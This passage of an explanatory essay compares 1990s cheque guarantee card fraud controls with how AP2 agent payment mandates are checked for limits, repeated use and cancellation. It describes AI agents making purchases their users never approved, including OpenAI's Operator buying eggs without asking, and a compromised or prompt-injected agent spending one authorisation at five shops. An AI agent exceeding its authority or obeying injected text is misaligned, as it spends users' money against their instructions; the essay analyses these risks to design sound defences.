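A thief who used only the worst chain would have had about a 98% chance of passing all ten, compared with less than 2% at the best chain. Thieves who knew which shops were careless could keep to those, so careful checking at one chain may have sent some of the fraud elsewhere.

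### From signatures to PINs

One possible solution was to have a machine compare handwritten signatures. The Independent reported on a four-week trial at a sub-post office near Southampton, in which about 500 volunteers signed on a sheet of paper over an electromagnetic board. A computer compared the shape, timing and rhythm of each signature with those in its database. A thief who had only seen the finished signature on a card would find the rhythm hard to copy. But nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so the designers would still have had to decide how much variation to allow. Allowing more would mean rejecting fewer honest customers but accepting more forgeries.

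In the mid-2000s, Britain moved card payments to chip and PIN, which avoids this problem. The customer types a short number, and the chip on the card or the bank's computer checks whether it exactly matches the correct one, so the cashier doesn't have to judge anything. A busy cashier also can't easily skip the check, because the terminal prompts for the PIN. Cheques remained on paper, so shops that took them continued to compare signatures by eye until the guarantee scheme closed.

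A correct PIN shows only that the person entering it knows the number. A brother with his sister's card and PIN would pass, and so would a thief who had stolen the card after watching her type the PIN. The check's reliability also depends on how its result reaches everyone who relies on it. In 2010 researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a criminal could use some stolen cards in a shop without knowing the PIN. The system did not properly protect the record of how the customer had been verified, so the terminal could record that the PIN was correct when the card had never checked one.

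A similar weakness can arise with agents when one company checks a mandate on behalf of another. A merchant that delegates its AP2 checks to its payment processor needs to know that a confirmation that the mandate passed came from the processor and refers to this order. Otherwise an attacker could forge the confirmation instead of the signature.

### How software can get an exact comparison wrong

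A digital signature check is exact, like a PIN check, and the ten-thousandth check of the day is as reliable as the first. Working software never rejects a signature for looking slightly different from last time, but honest orders can still fail for other reasons. For example, AP2 requires software to match the exact version of the mandate format, so a shop with old software may refuse a valid mandate that uses a newer version.

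However, the digital check is weaker than the cashier's against theft. A thief with a stolen card still had to imitate the owner's handwriting and ran some risk of being caught with every cheque, while a thief with a stolen secret key can produce perfect signatures. If 8 orders in 10,000 came from thieves with stolen keys, the signature check would stop none of them. The merchant would have to rely on other safeguards, such as spending limits, cancelled keys and ordinary fraud checks.

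The check also depends on which hash the software compares with the signature. In the toy example earlier, the public key was 33 and 3, the hash of the order was 4 and the signature was 16. Suppose an attacker alters the order so that its hash becomes 5, but the message still contains the old hash, 4. A correct program calculates the hash from the order itself, gets 5 and rejects the signature. A badly written program takes the 4 from the message. It raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and correctly gets a remainder of 4, so it reports a valid signature even though the signature was made for the old order.

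In AP2, the merchant guards against this by comparing the mandate's hash with its own order. If the merchant's software omits that step, the agent could use a valid mandate for the £179 printer to buy a £900 laptop. The payment processor's own check of the order should catch the mismatch. But if the merchant has delegated its check to the same processor, a single fault in the processor's software could defeat both checks.

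Faults like this have occurred in widely used software. In 2014 Apple fixed a bug in the code that its phones and computers used to set up secure connections. One duplicated line made the program skip a signature check and report success. In 2012 researchers at Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin found that software kits from Amazon and PayPal, which merchants used to send payment details, did not properly check digital certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a public key. As a result, an attacker who could intercept the connection could pose as the payment company.

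How often merchants make such mistakes with AP2 is unknown, because Aviv and colleagues found no public deployment to examine. The older cases do show that a fault in a shared software kit affects every merchant that uses it, whereas a cashier who didn't check the signature put only one shop's cheques at risk. Such a fault can also stay hidden for a long time, because legitimate orders still go through.

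A merchant could also reintroduce the cashier's problem by using a language model to judge whether a mandate looks valid. The model might miss a small difference or follow an instruction an attacker had hidden in the order. AP2 rules this out by requiring deterministic code.

Levi and colleagues signed badly on purpose to find out whether shops looked at signatures, and a merchant can test its software in much the same way. It could take the valid mandate for the printer and change one character, sign it with the wrong key, or attach it to a different order. If any of these orders goes through, a check is missing or faulty. A merchant that has delegated its checks to its payment company needs to send the test orders through that company's system, because the merchant's own software doesn't do the checking.

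## Checking limits and repeated use

A thief who copies a signature well enough, or steals a key, can pass every check described so far. The loss then depends on how much the thief can spend before somebody stops them. A shop can easily check a limit on a single purchase because it knows the amount, but checking a limit on total spending is harder because the shop would need to know what the same person has bought elsewhere.

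### What the cheque limits capped

The scheme capped each cheque and guaranteed only one per transaction. Without the second rule, a customer with a £50 card could have got around the cap by buying a £200 television with four cheques. A cashier could apply both rules in seconds without asking anyone.

Neither rule stopped a customer from writing another guaranteed cheque in the next shop. A thief with a £50 card and a book of 30 cheques could spend £50 in each of 30 shops, £1,500 in all, without exceeding the limit on any cheque. No shop could see the cheques passed in the others, and the bank found out only as they arrived for payment over the following days. Anyone who saved up several chequebooks, including the genuine account holder, could do far more damage. The Payments Council thought this stockpiling gave organised criminals an opportunity that was difficult to remove.

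The scheme did keep count of cash withdrawals. The cashier cancelled a square in the chequebook, so the next cashier could see that the customer had already made her one withdrawal that day. This worked without a telephone because the customer carried the record from branch to branch. But a customer with two chequebooks would have had two sets of squares, and shops didn't mark the squares for purchases.

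For purchases, then, the only limit on the total was the number of cheques in the book. Criminals priced stolen cheques and cards accordingly. Levi and colleagues found that a thief in London could sell cheques with a guarantee card for £3 to £10 per cheque. Debit cards were worth more, partly because a thief could keep using them without running out of cheques. One alleged fraudster obtained about £128,100 with stolen cheques and £100 cards, or roughly £1,000 per chequebook, the equivalent of ten cheques at the full limit.

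### How fraud followed the limit

When most cards had a £50 limit, about 90% of cheque frauds in shops were for between £40 and £50. The cap limited the loss on each cheque, but thieves also knew from it how much they could safely spend.

One bank gave Levi and colleagues its average loss on cards with each limit, assuming that the thief used ten cheques.

| Card limit | Ten cheques at the limit | Average loss | Loss as a share of ten cheques |
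|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £500 | £370 | 74% |
| £100 | £1,000 | £594 | 59% |
| £250 | £2,500 | £777 | 31% |

The percentages here differ from those in the original study, which reports a fall from 82% to 37%. Those figures don't follow from the losses and the ten-cheque assumption. Nine cheques would give 82% for the £50 card, but then the £250 card would come to 35%. The percentage falls either way, because raising the limit fivefold only roughly doubled the average loss. This may be because a £240 purchase attracted more attention than a £45 one.

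At one bank, possibly the same one, fraud was least common on the cards with the highest limit. The bank reported fraud on 1 in 416 of its £50 cards, 1 in 273 of its £100 cards and 1 in 1,028 of its £250 cards. If both sets of figures come from one bank, fraud cost it about 89p per £50 card issued, £2.18 per £100 card and 76p per £250 card. Banks may have given the highest limit only to customers they knew well.

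### Floor limits on card payments

Credit and debit cards had a floor limit instead. A shop could accept a card for amounts below this limit without contacting anyone, but had to ask for authorisation above it. Authorisation could catch overspending as well as stolen cards. Shops obtained it for about 80% of card transactions in the United States, but only 17% in Britain.

Cost was the main reason not to check every payment. An authorisation call cost about £1, and shops took five minutes on average to validate a card when one of the researchers asked them to check his. If a shop made a call for each of 10,000 small payments, the calls would cost £10,000. At the rate at which one chain received stolen cheques, 8 of those payments would be fraudulent. The average loss per misused card in a sample of lost and stolen Barclaycards was £513, so even if catching each fraudulent payment saved that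 much, the total saving would be about £4,100.

Checking only payments above a floor limit allowed thieves to make many small purchases. The misused Barclaycards had an average of 11.5 fraudulent transactions each, at about £45 per transaction. Some fraudsters paid shop staff to tell them the floor limit. Levi and colleagues recommended changing the limits remotely so that nobody could predict which amounts would go unchecked. Newer terminals could already check every payment between £40 and £50, or a sample of payments below the limit.

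A shared count was a more direct check on repeated use. One retail chain connected all the tills in each store to a single computer, which required a call once someone had used a card too often or spent too much on it. The chain knew of only two cards that had got past this check. A chip card could keep the total itself from shop to shop and refuse even a small payment once the customer reached a set limit.

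### Testing the printer order

In AP2, the principal sets the limits for each task and can restrict more than the amount. Suppose the principal who wants a printer has also approved five shops and one card. For the £179 order, the verifiers check the closed mandates against each constraint in the open ones.

| Constraint | Open mandate | This order | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line items | One printer from three models | One of those models | Merchant |
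| Allowed merchants | Five named shops | One of those shops | Merchant |
| Amount range | At most 20,000 pence | 17,900 pence | Credential provider |
| Allowed payees | The same five shops | One of those shops | Credential provider |
| Allowed payment instruments | One card | That card | Credential provider |
| Execution date | Friday at the latest | Wednesday | Credential provider |
| Reference | The open mandate for this printer | An order under that mandate | Credential provider |

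Where a card network takes part, it makes the same tests as the credential provider.

Most of these tests are simple comparisons, but the line-items test has to match every item in the order to something the principal asked for. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of pipes. Here, one unit can flow from the request for a printer to the printer in the order. That equals both the number of items requested and the number ordered, so the order passes. If the merchant adds a £15 cable, the order has two items but only one unit can flow, so the order fails.

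This method is useful when lists overlap. Suppose the principal wants two printers. The first can be model A or B, but the second must be model A. The order contains one of each. Software that matches model A with the first request has only model B left for the second, so it would wrongly refuse the order. The flow calculation matches model B with the first request and model A with the second.

Some of the other tests leave room for mistakes. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of pence or cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. It also has a constraint for a total budget but doesn't specify the unit. If one company's software writes a £200 budget as 20,000 and another's reads that number as pounds, the agent can spend £20,000.

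The date test can also fail if the verifier's software skips it when a closed mandate omits the payment date. An omitted date means that the payment is immediate, so the software has to test today's date.

The reference constraint is meant to stop the agent from spending the printer money on something else. To check it, the credential provider needs to know which open checkout mandate the order came from. But the agent normally sends the checkout mandate to the merchant, so the provider needs another way to find this out.

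### Who can count repeated use

An order can pass all seven tests even if the agent has already bought a printer. The merchant knows only about its own orders. For privacy, the agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate that a verifier needs, so the merchant may see its own name on the list but not the names of the other shops. A payment processor sees the orders of all the merchants it serves, but it may not serve all five shops.

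The credential provider is better able to count payments, because it receives a payment mandate each time the agent wants to use the card. A card network could also count payments made through different providers, if it receives the mandates.

AP2 requires a count for two constraints, recurrence and budget. A recurrence constraint lets an agent use the same open mandate repeatedly, for example once a month for up to 12 months. The budget constraint limits the total of those payments. Before approving a payment, the verifier must add it to the earlier ones and check that the sum is within the budget. The printer mandate has neither constraint because the principal wants only one purchase.

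An agent provider could try to force a count by adding a recurrence constraint with a maximum of one. However, the rule allows a payment if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", and it doesn't specify whether these include the payment being checked. If they don't, the count is one when the second payment arrives, so that payment also passes.

### One authorisation at five shops

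Suppose each of the five shops sells an acceptable printer for exactly £200, and an attacker controls the agent. The agent gets a signed order from every shop. For each order, it signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key, then presents them all at once.

Every signature is genuine, and each merchant sees an approved printer and its own name on the list. The credential provider finds each £200 payment within the £200 limit. The principal authorised £200 but faces charges of £1,000 unless some party keeps a count across all five shops.

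A count can still fail if the requests arrive together. The provider's software might read the record for all five requests before updating it for any of them, find no earlier use each time, and approve every payment. The software must therefore check and update the record in one indivisible step, so that only the first request succeeds. A count can also fail if each provider keeps its own. If the principal had approved two cards from different providers, each provider could allow one purchase, for a total of £400.

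Dakota, whose payment service lets customers set mandates for agents, addresses a similar problem by requiring an overall limit, on either the value or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee to a mandate. Without that limit, each payee has its own budget, so adding a payee increases what the agent can spend even though nobody has changed an amount.

### A rule that relies on the agent

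Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses the case of the five shops with a rule for the agent to follow. An agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. The agent can therefore try the next shop if one refuses the printer order, but it must stop once a shop accepts.

The same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's security guidance assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads changes what it does. An agent under an attacker's control can ignore the rule, just as someone holding a chequebook can keep writing cheques after being asked to stop at one.

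In the specification, the credential provider verifies the payment mandate under AP2's general rules and tests its constraints. These steps don't explicitly include checking whether the agent has already used an open mandate that allows a single purchase, so a provider needs to build that check into its own software.

AP2's sample mandates contain a nonce, a random value that a verifier can record to recognise a second copy of the same closed mandate. This helps against a thief who copies the mandate from a computer log, but it doesn't stop the agent from using its own key to sign a new closed mandate, with a new nonce, for each shop.

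Honest agents can also cause duplicate purchases. Suppose a merchant takes the £179 payment, but a network fault prevents the receipt from reaching the agent. Software often retries a request that gets no answer. Under AP2's rule, the agent should instead wait for a rejection before retrying, but none will come because the order succeeded.

A credential provider can handle repeated use of an open mandate by recording which order used it. If the agent repeats that order, the provider returns the original result without approving a second charge, and it refuses any different order.

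### What single-use enforcement costs

In February 2026, before version 0.2 of AP2, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied repeated use under version 0.1, which AP2's roadmap presented as an initial specification for the core design and the most common uses. They found that version 0.1 did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been accepted, and did not strictly tie a mandate to the intended merchant at the moment of use (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026).

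One verifier, built to sit between agents and merchants, makes two extra checks. The first compares details such as the agent, the merchant and the task with a hash in the mandate. The second records the mandate's nonce and rejects the mandate if that nonce appears again.

In simulated attacks, this verifier stopped every attempt to misuse a mandate, while a basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. The basic verifier was bound to miss these attacks, so its score doesn't show how often a real payment company would miss them.

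When tested on its own, the single-use check stopped an attacker from repeating a purchase in the same setting, but not from redirecting a mandate to another merchant. The comparison of details, also tested on its own, stopped redirection but allowed repeats.

Both checks were fast. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took less than four thousandths of a second, including about one thousandth of a second to record the nonce. In 1990 a shop could save £1 and several minutes by not checking a small payment, but a credential provider saves almost nothing by skipping the count, so the old argument for a floor limit is much weaker here.

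The record of nonces may need more storage than the study suggests. Lan and colleagues ran this test for ten seconds, and the record took up about 12 megabytes. Their verifier could delete each nonce quickly, typically after 60 seconds, because it rejected any mandate older than that. But a principal might give an agent three days to find a printer, and the verifier would then have to keep the nonce for that long. At the test's rate of 10,000 payments a second and the same entry size, three days of records would need about 310 gigabytes. A large payment company could easily store this, and most would need far less, since the test's rate is higher than Visa's average.

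Version 0.2 deals with much of the redirection problem. A closed payment mandate names the payee and is tied to one order, so an attacker can't use it at a different shop. To enforce single use, however, a provider has to record the open mandate as well as the nonce in each closed one. The record also has to cover every shop where the agent could use the open mandate, because a verifier that protects only one of the five shops would detect just one purchase.

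### Mandates without constraints

A verifier can test only the limits that an open mandate contains. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) reports that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, for purchases where the principal is present, sets no constraints. The other, for an absent principal, sets an amount range and a list of allowed payees.

AP2's software checks each constraint in a list and reports any that fail, so an empty list produces no violations, as AP2's own tests confirm.

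This matters less while the principal is present to approve the final order and price, but the approval screen is then the only limit on the purchase. A developer might also start from this sample and later let the agent buy without supervision. If the developer forgot to add constraints, a stolen or misdirected agent could spend any amount at any shop until the mandate expired.

The cheque scheme had a safer default, which limited the guarantee to £50 if a card's hologram showed no amount. A credential provider could add a similar safeguard by refusing any open payment mandate that has no maximum amount, or by asking the principal to approve the final purchase.

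Even well-chosen constraints have no effect on orders outside AP2. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping through agents, AP2 applies only if both the business and the agent's platform declare that they support it (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

### Positive pay as a closer precedent

Companies that write many cheques can use a stronger check than signature comparison. With positive pay, a service that many US banks offer, a company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, with each cheque's number, amount and often the payee. When a cheque arrives that matches an entry, the bank pays it and marks the entry as used. If there is no match, the bank asks the company whether to pay.

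Suppose a company writes cheque number 1041 to a stationer for $640. If a thief changes the amount to $6,400, the cheque no longer matches the list, however good the signature is. If the thief makes a perfect copy instead, the bank pays whichever cheque arrives first and questions the second, again regardless of the signature.

An AP2 mandate is more like an entry on this list than the signature on a guarantee card, because in both systems the payer sets out what they have authorised and the verifier compares the payment with it. When the principal is present, the closed payment mandate gives the exact amount and payee. An open mandate may allow several payees and a range of amounts. A purchase that fits the mandate can still be one the principal didn't want.

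Positive pay and AP2 differ mainly in how the information reaches the bank. A company sends its positive pay list directly, so the person presenting a cheque has no control over it. In AP2, the agent carries the mandate. The signature prevents the agent from changing the mandate, but the credential provider has to keep its own record to prevent repeated use.

The provider could create that record when it first receives the mandate. It would be better protected if the trusted surface, where the principal approved the mandate, sent the provider a copy directly. The provider could then also reject a mandate made with a stolen signing key, unless the thief could send false copies too. This would be simplest where one company runs both the trusted surface and the credential provider, as AP2 allows.

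The provider's record would have one unused entry for the printer, allowing a single purchase of up to £200 by Friday. If an attacker sent orders to all five shops, the provider would approve the first, mark the entry as used and refuse the other four before releasing any money.

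## Checking whether the authority has been withdrawn

A credential provider that records each use of a mandate can stop an agent from buying a second printer. But the principal might find a spare printer on Tuesday night and no longer want to buy one. The mandate would still have a valid signature and would not expire until Friday, so an order on Wednesday would pass every check described so far.

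Cheque guarantee cards had the same weakness, because a cashier couldn't tell from the card whether it had been reported stolen. The account holder also couldn't stop a guaranteed cheque, so reporting the theft helped only if the next shop heard about it before accepting a cheque.

### Misuse before and after the report

Card issuers distinguished "pre-block" fraud, which happened before the customer reported the loss, from "post-block" fraud, which happened afterwards. Better lists of stolen cards could reduce only post-block fraud.

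Levi and colleagues' sample of lost and stolen Barclaycards gives some idea of how long the first period lasted, although these were credit cards. More than 80% of the customers realised within a day that their card was missing, and 12% took two or three days. Once they knew, more than 80% told the bank within an hour. The real delays may have been longer, because Barclaycard itself asked the questions and customers were in theory liable for losses until they reported the card missing. The bank noticed first in only three cases.

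A few heavily used cards pushed up the average of 11.5 fraudulent transactions per misused card. Eighteen cards had more than 20 fraudulent transactions each and together accounted for at least two fifths of the fraudulent transactions in the sample. Levi and colleagues don't say how many of these transactions took place after the cards were reported missing. Still, a bank has far more chances to stop a thief who uses a card 50 times than one who uses it once.

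### How shops learned of stolen cards

One store card company still supplied a typed list of stolen cards, which shops taped to the side of the till. Staff checked such lists irregularly, and many were out of date.

Some shops had small electronic files instead. These held from about 1,000 to 8,000 card numbers, and even 8,000 would not cover a week's card losses. One chain loaded new numbers twice a week, and another did so daily in three of its stores. Some thieves used a card on the first day, put it away for months until they expected its number to have dropped off the file, and then used it again.

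Midland Bank ran a telephone service that shop staff could ring if they were suspicious of a cheque guarantee card. Twenty card issuers reported their missing cards to it. In the last nine months of its 1990 operation it received 26,000 calls, but 12,000 were about cards from issuers that didn't belong, since Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest had their own services. Of the 14,000 calls about members' cards, 1,260 concerned a card listed as lost or stolen. The banks estimated that each of these calls saved £500, or £630,000 in total, while the service cost less than £50,000 to run. It would have covered that cost even if each call had saved only £40.

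When staff asked about a member's card, it was on the list about 1 time in 11. At the retail chain mentioned earlier, only 8 in every 10,000 cheques were stolen, so suspicion was a fairly good guide when staff acted on it. They seldom did, given that fraudsters passed some 600,000 cheques a year.

Checking a card by phone could be slow. Callers at first got through in about 17 seconds on average, but after the service moved from London to Leicester, one retailer complained of waiting more than an hour and a half for a return call. A check on one researcher's own card, from a different issuer, took nine minutes and two calls. Thieves usually left the shop rather than wait, so the delay fell mainly on honest customers. One chain reported almost no successful arrests unless store detectives were already suspicious, and another reported many violent incidents during such calls. Even if nobody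 was arrested, a call could prevent a loss when the thief fled without the card or the goods.

A newer system called Cardcast came closer to what merchants would need for agents. Issuers sent it details of stolen cards, which reached its database in about three minutes, and it broadcast them to shops over spare BBC satellite capacity. Staff swiped each card and saw a red light if it was stolen, so the check didn't depend on their becoming suspicious. But only three sites had Cardcast by 1991, and one major issuer refused to join because it backed a rival system.

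### Looking for misuse before anyone reports it

Barclaycard also tried to find stolen cards before their owners noticed they were missing. The consultants Touche Ross built a program called Fraudwatch, based on what the bank's fraud investigators knew about how thieves spend. It picked out accounts with suspicious spending patterns, and staff telephoned the customers to ask whether they still had their cards.

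In a trial in March and April 1990, Fraudwatch flagged 1,120 accounts. Investigators eventually identified 67 frauds, 59 of them among the flagged accounts. So about 1 in 19 flagged accounts was fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 12,000 for the bank's conventional program, which listed far more names than staff could investigate.

Most customers who were called were pleased that someone was watching their account, though the bank rang some of them more than once. The trial didn't check payments as they happened, so a thief could keep spending until the program ran and somebody phoned the customer. Levi and colleagues thought the system would be much more valuable if it worked live, because the first few days after a theft were critical. They also expected thieves to change their habits once they learned what it looked for.

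### Expiry, lists and live queries

The simplest way to end an agent's authority is to let it expire. A verifier needs only a clock, so the check reveals nothing to anyone and works even when the issuer's computers are down. But expiry can't end the authority early. *SoK* (2024), a review of digital identity systems, explains that shorter-lived credentials limit the resulting damage but have to be replaced more often by their issuers.

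AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished its task, and one of its example mandates lasts an hour. The printer mandate has to last until Friday because the principal has gone offline and can't approve a new one every hour. The agent's provider could renew it automatically, but then the agent would depend on the provider's service being available, and the provider would need to know when to stop.

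The key that signs the mandate also has to expire. In another of AP2's examples, the credential in the principal's wallet is valid for more than six years. A stolen wallet key would remain useful until the credential expired, unless the bank cancelled it first.

An issuer can end authority early by publishing a list. The IETF's *Token Status List* (2024), a draft from the main internet standards body, proposes a compact version. Each mandate or credential has a numbered place on the list, and typically a single bit at that place shows whether it is still valid. A verifier downloads the whole list and looks up the number. A list covering a million mandates would take up 125 kilobytes before compression, which avoids the problem of the 8,000-card file. The issuer can see that someone downloaded the list but not which mandate they were checking. The IETF's steering group approved the specification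 in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026).

A merchant that checks a downloaded list may not learn of a cancellation immediately. The payment project oid4pay's *Status list* documentation describes a list that its server rebuilds every 60 seconds and merchants download every five minutes, so a cancellation could take about six minutes to reach a merchant. Lists for older kinds of certificate can be updated much less often. *zk-X509* (2026), a design for proving identity with such certificates, puts the usual interval between updates at 24 hours, and up to 72 at some Korean authorities. In that design the person proving their identity also supplies the list, so someone with a cancelled certificate could supply one from before the cancellation that hasn't yet expired. A merchant can avoid this by fetching the list itself. If the issuer's server is down, the merchant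 can keep using its last copy for a while, but has to decide how old a copy to accept.

A live query to the issuer gives the most recent answer. Web browsers have used such queries to check the certificates that identify websites. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. That is more than the number of payments Visa processes in a year, and far more than telephone checks could have handled.

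Let's Encrypt nevertheless ended the service in August 2025 and now publishes lists instead. Its main reason was privacy, because each query showed which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Running the service also took considerable resources. A printer shop's query about an agent's mandate would likewise tell the issuer where the principal was shopping. If the issuer's server doesn't answer, the shop has to refuse a possibly valid order or accept a possibly cancelled one, so an attacker with a cancelled mandate would have a reason to block the query.

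### What AP2 leaves open

Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't specify how a principal withdraws a mandate. Its rules for verifiers include no revocation check, although they leave signature chain checks to a separate specification. A provider may add other standard fields to a mandate, and one of these could give the mandate's place on a status list. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) covers the signed format that AP2 uses for mandates. But a merchant that follows AP2's own list of checks might never look at the status list field.

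The credential provider is the best place to check for cancellation, as it is for counting repeated use. If the provider checks its own record before releasing a token, the check reveals nothing new about the principal. It also adds little risk of an outage, since the payment already depends on the provider.

The principal's cancellation has to reach the credential provider without passing through the agent. A "cancel" button that only tells the agent to stop would be useless if an attacker controlled the agent. The trusted surface could send the cancellation directly, but AP2 defines no message for it. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Mandate Cancellation Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, proposes a standard record of who cancelled a mandate, why and from what date. Such a record could help companies agree on what a cancellation means, but the format is an individual proposal and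 not part of AP2.

A principal who can't cancel the mandate can still ask the bank to block the card. In AP2's standard card payments, the merchant or its processor sends each transaction to the card issuer for approval, so a block can take effect immediately. A shop accepting a guaranteed cheque had no such step. But blocking the card also blocks purchases by the principal and by every other agent that uses it.

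A verifier should record what it checked, whichever method it uses. *OpenAgenet* (2026), which proposes a set of rules for networks of agents, would have each result include the source of the status information, when the verifier obtained it and how fresh it was. Without these details, "valid" could mean that a merchant asked the issuer a second ago or that it used yesterday's list.

### Cancelling work that an agent has passed on

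Telling an agent to stop may not stop everything it has started. Suppose the printer agent asks another company's agent to reserve a printer and complete the order when the price falls. The principal then cancels the task, the printer agent confirms the cancellation, and its program shuts down. The other company's agent still has the instruction in its queue and can complete the order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case like this and propose a barrier at every service that can carry out the final action. Once the barrier is in place, the service refuses any action that depends on the cancelled authority, even one already in the queue. In their tests, a late action went through in all three runs that cancelled the task or the authority without a barrier, and failed in both runs with one. The tests were built to show late actions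 going through, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

A simple cascade, which cancels every delegation further down the chain, can cancel too much. If two principals use the same price-comparison agent, one of them cancelling shouldn't cut off the other. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, argue that an agent should lose its authority only if every route by which it received that authority depended on the cancelled delegation. They replayed 500 runs of agent workflows and found 320 cases in which a simple cascade would have cut off a shared agent that another route still authorised. A cascade confined to one company's records cancels too little, because it misses agents at other companies. Liu and colleagues don't address how quickly the cancellation reaches each agent.

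One way to limit that delay is to make each agent's credential lapse unless the agent above it keeps proving that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme of this kind. The scheme needs no cancellation message, but a network fault could also shut down agents that are still authorised. The delay can build up along the chain. If each proof lasts 30 seconds and each agent stops only when the proof it received runs out, an agent three steps down could continue for 90 seconds.

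Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents, which makes cancellation simpler for now. An open mandate is tied to one agent's key, so a second agent can search for printers but can't sign the order. A payment token that the provider has already released can still outlast a cancellation. AP2 allows but doesn't require providers to invalidate such tokens when an agent submits overlapping mandates. A provider that accepts cancellations should also invalidate any unused token issued under the cancelled mandate.

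### How many purchases can get through

Delay matters more when an agent can buy many things quickly. Suppose an office lets an agent restock supplies under a mandate that allows repeated purchases, and an attacker makes the agent buy a £20 item every 10 seconds. If the office cancels the mandate just after the verifier has updated its status record, and the verifier relies on that record for 15 minutes, 90 purchases totalling £1,800 can pass after the cancellation.

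| How the verifier learns of the cancellation | Longest delay | Purchases that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| List updated daily | 24 hours | 8,640 |
| One-hour expiry, no list | 1 hour | 360 |
| Status record up to 15 minutes old | 15 minutes | 90 |
| List rebuilt every minute, downloaded every five | About 6 minutes | 36 |
| Live query | Almost none | Only those already approved |

A thief with 30 stolen cheques had to visit 30 shops, which could easily take days. An AI agent could make 30 purchases in five minutes, so a daily update of cancellations that would have been good enough for a shop in 1990 is far too slow for an agent. But a live check now costs very little, so a credential provider has much less excuse for relying on an old record. A cap on the agent's total spending also limits the loss, however late the cancellation arrives.

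Even a live query can't stop the misuse until someone cancels the mandate. Each hour the misuse goes unnoticed allows another 360 purchases, four times as many as the 15-minute record allows after cancellation. If the office took a day to notice, as some of the Barclaycard customers did, replacing that record with a live query would reduce the total from 8,730 purchases to 8,640.

Under AP2, the signed payment receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network. An attacker who controls the agent could hide the receipt from the principal, so the credential provider should notify the principal directly. The provider could also look for unusual payments, as Fraudwatch did, but check each payment before approving it. If a payment looked unusual, the provider could pause the mandate while it waits for the principal to reply. A legitimate agent may buy in bursts or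 at three in the morning, so the provider would have to learn what is unusual for that agent rather than for a human shopper.

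## When a valid signature does not reflect what the principal wanted

The checks described so far are meant to stop people from using authority that isn't theirs. But in the cheque scheme's last years, such people caused only a small part of the losses. The Payments Council put third-party fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, at £6 million in 2008. Account holders cost the banks £37 million through their own fraud and cheques they couldn't cover.

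The £37 million includes losses from customers who never meant to pay and from customers who ran out of money, because some banks couldn't separate first-party fraud from ordinary bad debts. It is an underestimate, since some banks couldn't tell which of their bad debts came from guaranteed cheques and left them out. The Payments Council roughly estimated the missing debts at another £10 million.

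Account holders were responsible for 86% of the £43 million in recorded fraud and bad debts. Their signatures were normally genuine, so even a forensic examiner would have accepted the cheques. A bank could reduce these losses by issuing cards more selectively, but not by asking shops to check signatures more carefully.

Agents can also cause losses when the signature is genuine, but often for a different reason. A customer who defrauded her bank caused the loss deliberately, and the bank paid for it. An honest principal who sends an agent to buy a printer may still get the wrong one, because the agent misunderstood the request or a seller misled it.

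### What the customer had done before she signed

The customer who bought the £42 drill had already chosen it and seen its price when she signed. Her signature did not prove either fact, but there was little need for proof, because she was there with the goods, spending her own money, and any mistake in choosing the drill was hers.

Even a principal who is present to approve a purchase may see only the printer the agent picked, not the 20 it passed over. When the principal is offline, the agent's signature on the final order shows only that the agent's software approved it. A verifier can confirm that the order is within the limits, but not that the principal would have chosen this printer.

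Without mandates, a shop has even less evidence of what the principal wanted. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user may have given the agent access to the shop account weeks earlier, possibly with permission to check out. The shop sees valid access but cannot see the instruction not to buy, which never left the agent provider's systems.

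### Purchases the principal didn't ask for

Something very similar had already happened in February 2025. Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address, and it needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search. In under ten minutes it had bought a dozen eggs and paid for delivery. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, records a cost of $31.43.

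Operator already had a safeguard against this. When OpenAI launched it, Futurism reported that the agent was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally did not ask. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

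AP2 would have handled the egg purchase better, provided the agent could pay only with a mandate. Fowler had approved a search, not a purchase, so the agent would have had no mandate to present and the credential provider would have refused to release a payment token. This separates permission to search from permission to buy without relying on the agent to ask first. AP2 offers no protection if the agent can log in to a shop account and use a card stored there.

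Other reports involve persuasion or excessive permissions. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal staff persuaded an AI agent to hand over its whole stock for nothing, along with a games console and a live fish. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports unauthorised card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw. That entry is a brief AI-generated summary, and none of these cases shows how common the problem is. The principal may also have to pay, since banks treat a wrong purchase by an agent as authorised, according to an identity company's chief executive in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

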